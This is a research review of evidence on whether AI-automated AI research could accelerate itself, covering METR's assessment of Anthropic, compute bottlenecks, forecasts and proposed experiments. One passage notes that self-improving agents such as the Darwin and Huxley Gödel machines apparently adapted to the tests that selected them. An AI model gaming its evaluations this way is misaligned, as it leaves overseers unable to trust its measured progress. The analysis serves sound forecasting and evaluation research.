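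In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace much of this trouble to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and large ones much less so. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no clear relation between size and performance. With 256 combinations, a regular pattern appeared even in models of 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics chip. A pattern fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of one with 268 million.

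They then used small models to test where to place the normalisation layers in a Transformer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The whole study used about as much computing power as a handful of training runs of a billion-parameter model, and its results favoured the arrangement that is now standard. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew the answer. Extrapolating much further also became unreliable, and under one way of fitting the curves, the other arrangement eventually came out ahead.

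Tuning can determine whether a new optimiser, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training, looks useful in large models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as the usual one, AdamW, in models with 1.2 billion parameters, though their advantage was larger in smaller models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that three newer optimisers kept their advantage as models grew, provided that the settings were adjusted correctly for size. With a slightly worse rule for adjusting them, one of the three was again less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. So some ideas that seem to fail in large models may only need better settings, which extra researchers can look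 for. The search need not take many chips. In *μpscaling small models* (2026), choosing settings on smaller versions of three networks cut the compute for each tuning run by a factor of 16 to 48.

Shrinking experiments once doesn't remove the bottleneck, however. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number is then fixed again. If labour and experiments are complements, progress soon reaches the new limit. To keep raising it, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments, and the extrapolation results suggest that this gets harder as the gap in size widens.

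### Better, cheaper and faster experiments

Extra researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop runs that are clearly failing. Some of these savings are limited. If half of a laboratory's experiments are a waste of time, perfect selection can only double the number of useful ones. Better ideas might bring larger gains. Davidson's post cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. That is a guess by a few people, but the manufacturing estimates would miss any such gain because they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones.

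More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles too, even if these two inputs are perfect complements. The limit on research effort therefore rises as software improves, and the question is again whether improvements become harder to find faster than effort grows.

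This reply works if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. If they need experiments that use a sizeable share of the company's chips, better software makes each run more capable but doesn't allow more of them. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends entirely on the number of large experiments, but it doesn't show that large experiments are unimportant. If growing scale produced much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the rate of discovery could have fallen without anyone noticing.

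Training time is another constraint, which companies could ease by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much this would slow the acceleration. In a typical case of accelerating progress, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the training time to keep up takes one more doubling, for a total of six. Including this hardly changed their results. But seven halvings would shorten a three-month training run to about 17 hours, and at some point setting up and checking each run would take longer than the run itself.

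### How far and how fast software could go

Forethought's simulation starts when AI replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, while the number of chips stays the same. The simulation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, with equal weights for each.

Davidson and Houlden assume strongly diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast, because they duplicate some work and compute doesn't grow with their number. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast adds no duplication and multiplies the pace by a further 5.5, for a total speed-up of 15 times. After comparing this with other estimates, mostly guesses by AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden chose a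 cautious range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

What happens next depends on *r*. Their median is 1.2, which they reach in several steps:

| Step | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Count new abilities as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, harnesses and similar gains | 4 |
| Allow for compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Remove gains that came from working at new scales | 1.7 |
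| Allow for easy gains used up before full automation | 1.2 |

The fourth step is a smaller cut than Ho and Whitfill's threefold one because Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments are the large ones, and growth in computing power hadn't increased the number of those. Dividing 4 by 3 instead would give 1.3, and the next step would reduce that to 0.75. So whether the median estimate is above or below the threshold depends on how much past progress came from growing compute.

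One estimate of how far software is from its limits compares AI with the human brain. It assumes that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ calculations, and puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient, with a range from 100 to a million.

Software could probably become more efficient than the brain, too. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than would be ideal for an AI model of that size. People also spend most of their time outside their speciality and can't copy knowledge from one brain to another. Davidson and Houlden guess that such factors leave room for another 4 to 10 factors of ten. The total would then be 6 to 16, with each factor equal to about a year of AI progress at recent rates.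 They call the uncertainty massive, and the largest gain they found in the historical data was a factor of 100 over three years.

In the model, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below one about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then begins to slow. In the median case, progress therefore accelerates only temporarily.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten. A year of progress means the amount that software and chips together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of this progress to software, so for software alone to produce three years of progress in one year, it would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

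The 60% is not the probability that software escapes diminishing returns. The initial speed-up exceeds six in about 60% of the assumed range, so many simulations could pass the three-year mark even if progress never accelerated after that. The result also depends on the assumed elasticity. With the manufacturing figure of about 0.7, even unlimited labour would raise research effort less than sixfold at first, and passing the mark would depend on experiments needing less compute. Allowing for these bottlenecks, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance in the earlier post that effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

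### Data and human judgement

Some of the progress that these estimates count as software came from better training data, which a system may not be able to produce by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress came from better data. They think that filtering web text probably brings a one-time gain, whereas AI could help create new exercises for later stages of training. Such exercises are easiest to create where a computer can check the answers.

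Small experiments are least useful for questions about data. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models have similar abilities when they predict text equally well and were trained on the same data. When the training data differ, a better prediction score does not reliably indicate a more capable model. Researchers comparing datasets may therefore need larger models, which makes it harder to solve shortages of data and chips together.

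Human judgement could also be a bottleneck if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. Recent evidence suggests this bottleneck is weakening. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But in a METR experiment published in July, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, then almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour on the same task fell much more slowly, so the agents had run out of ideas while further improvements were still possible. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models may do better.

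In Tadepalli's model, the human bottleneck eases quickly as AI becomes able to do more research tasks. The model assumes unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. Research could then go at most about 6 times as fast once AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as fast once it can do 90%, because the same number of people can concentrate on the few tasks that remain. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so these figures apply only if chips for experiments don't run short first.

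## What the faster progress at AI companies shows

Most estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all AI research. Since 2025, AI has done a growing share of it at the leading companies, so their records give a first look at the feedback loop in operation. The pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled. A loop strong enough to escape diminishing returns would produce such a speedup, but so would a weaker loop or a one-time improvement.

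### Why more code is not more research

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's new code. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude's share had passed 80%, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

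Claude's share of the code is even weaker evidence. Suppose people write as much code as before, and for each of their lines Claude adds four lines of minor tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Claude's share is then 80%, but research goes hardly any faster. Some of the extra code at Anthropic does work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. But without Claude, the company would probably have left many of the errors unfixed, so it did not gain four years of research.

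Writing code is only one step in research. Anthropic found that once engineers could produce code much faster, reviewing it became a bottleneck. Its staff also have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Some of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research. In one, the company asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training runs did not speed up this much. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

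In another experiment, Claude agents designed their own studies of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. But humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

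Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course, and Mythos Preview made the better research decision in 64% of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, a judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

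### How much faster researchers work

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code would raise research output. If code and other work matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every standard economic model Kwa tried. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which would be wrong if Claude's code is longer than necessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

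Survey estimates of how much AI helps people with their work vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May survey by METR (2026), people thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that are not worth much.

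Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from April, explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. The post says it was very unlikely that AI was already that useful. By October, informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff voted by adding emoji to messages, gave an average speed-up of about 12 times with the company's best internal model. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

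### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can work much faster without the company's models improving any faster, for instance if they spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish. The best evidence on how fast the models themselves are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a lot of internal data but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. It redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

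Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

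METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most but not all of the team supported this conclusion.

The main public evidence is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it calls AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, one fits a straight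 line to the scores over time up to a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

METR found that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in how METR set up the analysis. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

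When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened. METR also noted that Anthropic might have been unusually slow before October 2025, and that its models' scores on many benchmarks now have little room left to rise.

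METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution came from helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

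The 80% estimate is a judgement that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted the data they would need to tell what caused the acceleration: key measures of the intermediate steps, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company argued that publishing them could help other developers speed up. METR is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Still, its estimate of AI's share is weaker evidence than its estimate of the growth in AECI, which at least has a public graph to support it.

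Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

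### What can double the rate of progress

The commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that when a capability index rises in a straight line, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. A steeper straight line therefore means faster exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep curving upwards with no outside help.

Dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies a little over 15 points a year before October 2025. The table shows three invented histories with similar rates. In each, the index gains twice as many points in the year after the change as in the year before it.

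| Cause | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 15 points | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting step to a faster rate | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Feedback that compounds | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

METR had about one year of data after the change, so the yearly totals alone can't separate the three. The pattern within the year helps a little. A company might get a jump by releasing a much larger model, and Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe because they also lie above the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

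A jump could still account for part of the gain. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after staff first had Mythos. Dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. A series of increasingly steep lines would be a sign of compounding, but the graph has few models and large margins of error, and dprkay lists noise as a possible explanation.

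A lasting jump in the pace of progress could have come from a new training method. In a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic may have gained later from the same kind of training. This explanation fits METR's lower ratio for all developers, but it conflicts with METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

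Even if AI did cause the change, the feedback could be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose people produce a steady stream of improvements, and each one leads AI to find another that is half as large, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice what people would have achieved alone. Progress would settle at double the old rate, and it would gradually stop if people stopped contributing.

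On this simple reading, we can compare METR's result with Naam's estimate that each improvement leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, which requires each improvement to lead to another about 0.44 times as large. That is more than twice Naam's upper figure, but less than half the ratio required for a self-sustaining loop. The true figure would be higher if the later rounds of improvement haven't happened yet, since the full effect would then be larger than what METR saw.

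### More compute for experiments

Faster growth in research compute could also raise the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can buy more chips for experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to do so, because once AI let researchers test more ideas, extra compute for testing them became more valuable.

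Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To triple the pace of software progress with labour alone, a company would need about 7.4 times as much labour. If it triples research compute too, it only needs to triple labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying this to METR's 80%, AI would directly account for about 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. He says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

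This argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so it would be much stronger with figures for the compute the company actually used. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

For the AI industry as a whole, it is reasonable to credit AI with the extra compute too, because the company bought it to make use of AI. But progress that came from extra chips is not evidence about software on fixed hardware.

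Telling these explanations apart would require another year or two of index scores, with each model dated from when staff could first use it, and figures for training compute, research compute and staff numbers over the same period. A return to about 15 points a year would suggest a jump. A steady 30 points would fit a new training method or weak feedback. If the slope fell when growth in research compute slowed, compute was probably the cause. Compounding feedback would be the best explanation if the slope kept rising while the inputs grew no faster than before. The benchmarks would also have to stay hard enough to register the gains, since saturated tests could make accelerating progress look steady.

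### The 15% threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the ECI scale makes AI research at least roughly 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of their own productivity, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. A ten-point rise would make research about four times as productive at 15%, but only about 2.4 times as productive at 9%, which would not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress.

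Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is very uncertain and that the return has been increasing. The evidence published in November allows a rough update. At Anthropic, the median self-reported productivity gain was about fourfold in March, and the average was about twelvefold in October. At 29 points a year, AECI would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months. A threefold rise in productivity over 17 points is about 7% a point. If the true figure in March was only twofold and the October figure is right, the rise was sixfold, or about 11% a point. To reach 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise nearly elevenfold.

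Although progress is faster, the November figures do not put the loop above the threshold. Faster growth in the index lowers the estimated return, because it spreads the same rise in productivity over more points. But this update has all the weaknesses of the self-reports and compares two polls that asked different questions. It also treats a point of AECI as equal to a point of the public index, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Even so, the true return would be above 15% only if there were a large error, or several smaller ones in the same direction.

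### Cotra's extrapolation and the shorter forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its result is more dramatic than it looks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she infers from the doubled rate how much faster the researchers must be working.

AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If compute still contributes what it did, doubling total progress requires software to improve three times as fast if it used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it provided two thirds. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the pace of experiments stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy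 improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount in all.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A company could not get the same result by hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. The estimate is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but both are rough, so the agreement may be partly luck. The estimate would also be too high if research compute grew as fast as Tadepalli suspects.

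Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers further and so bringing the next models sooner. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under the same model of progress, each further doubling would take a lot more labour. If software used to provide half of progress, going from twice the original pace to four times would require software to improve seven times as fast as it originally did. That would take 49 times the original labour, compared with nine times for the first doubling, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The extrapolation therefore holds only if the next models multiply researchers' speed by at least another factor of five. That could happen, but a doubled rate so far doesn't show that it will.

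Other forecasters reacted strongly too. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, so it probably overlaps heavily with Cotra's.

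The change of view is worth taking seriously partly because the result surprised people who follow AI research closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If forecasters underestimated how much current models could help, they may also have underestimated how close AI is to doing all of the research. That would still leave open whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of it.

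Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this distinction in his response. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He divides the loop into three links:

- Better models provide more research labour. This link now looks much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in labour.
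- More labour produces more research overall. He changed his mind only slightly here, because a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.
- More research makes better models. He thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given amount of effort.

Davidson argues that extra labour has already doubled the pace without hitting a limit, which rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, and Cotra's reasoning requires software to improve faster than that. The argument is good if the supply of experiments stayed on its old trend. If research compute also grew faster, the faster progress is compatible with a much tighter bottleneck.

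In a revised version of the post, Davidson adds that it isn't clear why AI has helped so much. It may have sped up coding more than people expected, or it may be better at research itself. The difference matters because automating coding brings a one-time speed-up, and further acceleration has to come from better ideas or better choices of experiment.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, is more sceptical of the extrapolation. Engineers can now write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but they still need chips, power and clean data to run it. O'Shei expects faster labour to increase the demand for hardware and for checking results. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early slowdown, although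 Anthropic redacted the details, and a year is too short to rule out limits that take longer to appear.

### Counting discoveries

Public discoveries provide evidence that outsiders can count for themselves, without a company's internal data. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (listed in METR's *Notes*, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. Unlike benchmark scores, these records include problems that nobody had known how to solve.

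An increase in discoveries would still need careful interpretation. If companies found twice as many security flaws after spending four times as much on computing, they would have found half as many per dollar. The records also measure AI's effect on other fields, which may speed up more or less than AI research does. A burst of discoveries can use up what is left to find. A graph of the matrix multiplication exponent that ended in October 2026 would show a sharp acceleration, but the proof published a month later rules out any further gain.

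## Experiments and theoretical results that would decide the question

The leading AI companies have been changing their software, chips, staff and training methods all at once, so their records can't show what recursion contributes by itself. A controlled experiment could isolate its effect. Researchers would choose the scale for measuring improvement in advance, hold chips, money and human help fixed, run the system for several rounds, and measure the results on tasks that no version of it had seen. They would also need a control run in which the original version makes every change, because even an improver that never changes finds improvements for a while.

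Each agent experiment so far lacks part of this. CoEvoBench, for instance, kept its improvers fixed, and AIDE² compared two improvers with only three runs each.

### Comparing successive generations

Suppose a system, generation 0, rewrites itself repeatedly on the same chips and without human help, producing generations 1, 2, 3 and so on. Researchers then give each generation an identical copy of a program that no generation has worked on, such as one that trains a small language model. Each generation has 24 hours and the same budget to make the program more efficient. If later generations achieve bigger gains than earlier ones, by more than luck could explain, they are better at improving software.

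The generations might still not be improving fast enough, because the system's own code gets harder to improve as the easy changes run out. The researchers therefore also record how much each generation gains when it rewrites the system itself. In the control run, generation 0 makes all the changes, so the fall in its gains shows how quickly the work gets harder.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that an improver of constant skill gains a quarter less each round.

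| Growth in skill per generation | Gain on the untouched program, generations 0 to 3 (%) | Gain from the first four rewrites of the system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (as in the control run) | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 15, 11, 8 |
| 25% | 20, 25, 31, 39 | 20, 19, 18, 16 |
| 50% | 20, 30, 45, 68 | 20, 23, 25, 28 |

People who think recursion stalls expect one of the first two rows, where the system either never gets better at improving itself or gets better too slowly, while people who think recursion escapes diminishing returns expect the third. If the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, any row is possible, but changing the feedback should change which row the experiment produces. The same system might produce the second row when it can edit only its harness, and the third when it can also retrain its language model. Testing this view therefore takes at least two versions of the experiment,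 with different feedback strengths.

In this example, skill has to grow by a third each generation to keep the system's own gains at 20% a round. Generation 3 would then gain 47% on the untouched program. A gain of only 39% would mean the recursion was slowing down, though it might look like a success because it is nearly twice generation 0's gain.

The number of runs needed depends on how much chance affects each one. If gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 63 runs per generation to tell 20% from 25% reliably, but only about five to tell 20% from 39%. Comparing the first generation with the last therefore takes fewer runs than comparing it with the second. Twenty runs for each of four generations would total 80, about as many as CoEvoBench made with its main target model, so the experiment is affordable with small models. Letting the system retrain a leading language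 model every round would cost far more.

### How the comparison could mislead

Later generations may have adapted to the tests that selected them, as the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines seem to have done. The researchers should therefore use several unrelated programs and write them after the last generation is finished. Writing them that late also keeps the solutions out of the training data.

Researchers can also mistake gains from a better language model for recursive self-improvement, for example if someone swaps in a newer model between generations 0 and 3. To separate the causes, they can test all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new model. Suppose the old harness with the old model gains 20%, changing only the harness raises this to 22%, and changing only the model raises it to 37% (again, invented figures). Then most of the progress came from the new model, and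 so from whoever trained it. That progress would count as recursive only if the system had trained the new model itself, on its own fixed set of chips.

Three or four rounds may also be too few. Successive gains of 20%, 23% and 25% could be the start of an escape from diminishing returns or only a temporary rise. Ten rounds would be much better evidence than four, although no number of rounds can show that improvement never ends.

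Finally, the untouched program must have enough room to improve. If its efficiency could rise by at most 40%, generations with very different skills would all finish near 40%. Recording progress every hour would help tell them apart, since a better improver should at least reach that limit sooner.

### Experiments on data, compute and scale

The comparison would test a whole loop, while the tests Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed in 2025 would check the assumptions behind estimates of *r*, the returns to software research. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and from statistical analysis of messy historical data.

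One proposal is to measure how much software progress came from better data by training models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Suppose the old algorithm with old data needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain ability. New data alone cuts this to 25, a new algorithm alone to 40, and both together to 10. Data then accounts for 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If real results resembled these invented figures, a self-improving system would have to produce better data as well as better algorithms to match the historical pace of progress.

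Small versions of this experiment need only ordinary training runs. But when Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026, they cited conflicting arguments about data and no experiment of this kind. They contrasted Beren Millidge's argument with an earlier estimate that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that estimate is right, data may never become a bottleneck.

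Ho and Whitfill also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the innovations each team finds. This would show whether clever researchers can manage without extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a trial that randomises the amount of labour too, though they call it expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would be cheaper. METR's July experiment on speeding up a training program partly addressed this by comparing returns to AI and human labour, but it didn't randomise compute.

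The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to show how easily one can substitute for the other. In the formula with equal weights for labour and experiments, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33 times if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The answers for ten times the labour would be further apart, but managers have no experience of such a change.

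The last proposal is to check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach et al. and Lourie et al. have partly done this, but with models far smaller than the leading ones. Only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to test this at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill accept this and add that good experiments won't help much if people interpret them with a wrong model of research.

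### Data that companies could release

Companies could answer some of these questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues' list of what they should publish follows from their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first term, *r*, at about 1. The third is about 6.5, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their 15% threshold. If each point makes research roughly 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time.

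The threshold is sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 0.5, each point would have to add about 31%, and if *r* were 2, only about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, which determines *r*, among the three most serious gaps. The other two are how companies divide their research spending and how much AI contributes to the research. The table lists their main requests.

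| Quantity | What companies could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several sizes | How quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far they depend on scale |
| Research staff | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | How much human effort each improvement takes |
| Compute for experiments | Spending by research area over time | Whether a shortage of chips limits research |
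| Compute for running AI researchers | Spending by research area over time | How much research effort AI already supplies |
| AI's contribution | Randomised trials of more capable models, and results on real training problems | How strong the feedback is |

The trials in the last row would compare one AI model with a better one, because the condition depends on how much a slightly better model adds. Most productivity studies instead compare working with AI to working without it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching had made its research 15% more productive. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams the older model. The effect would be much easier to detect with models ten points apart.

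Companies have commercial reasons to keep most of this private. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted evidence, and outsiders can't properly check the finding without it.

### Indicators of automated research

Other proposals are for indicators that governments and the public could track. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for experts who disagree about how fast AI will progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, lists 14 indicators in three groups: broad abilities, benchmarks of AI research skills, and signs of how companies use AI in their own research. It marks three as especially valuable and easy to collect now: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research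 is advancing, and what researchers at the companies say about it.

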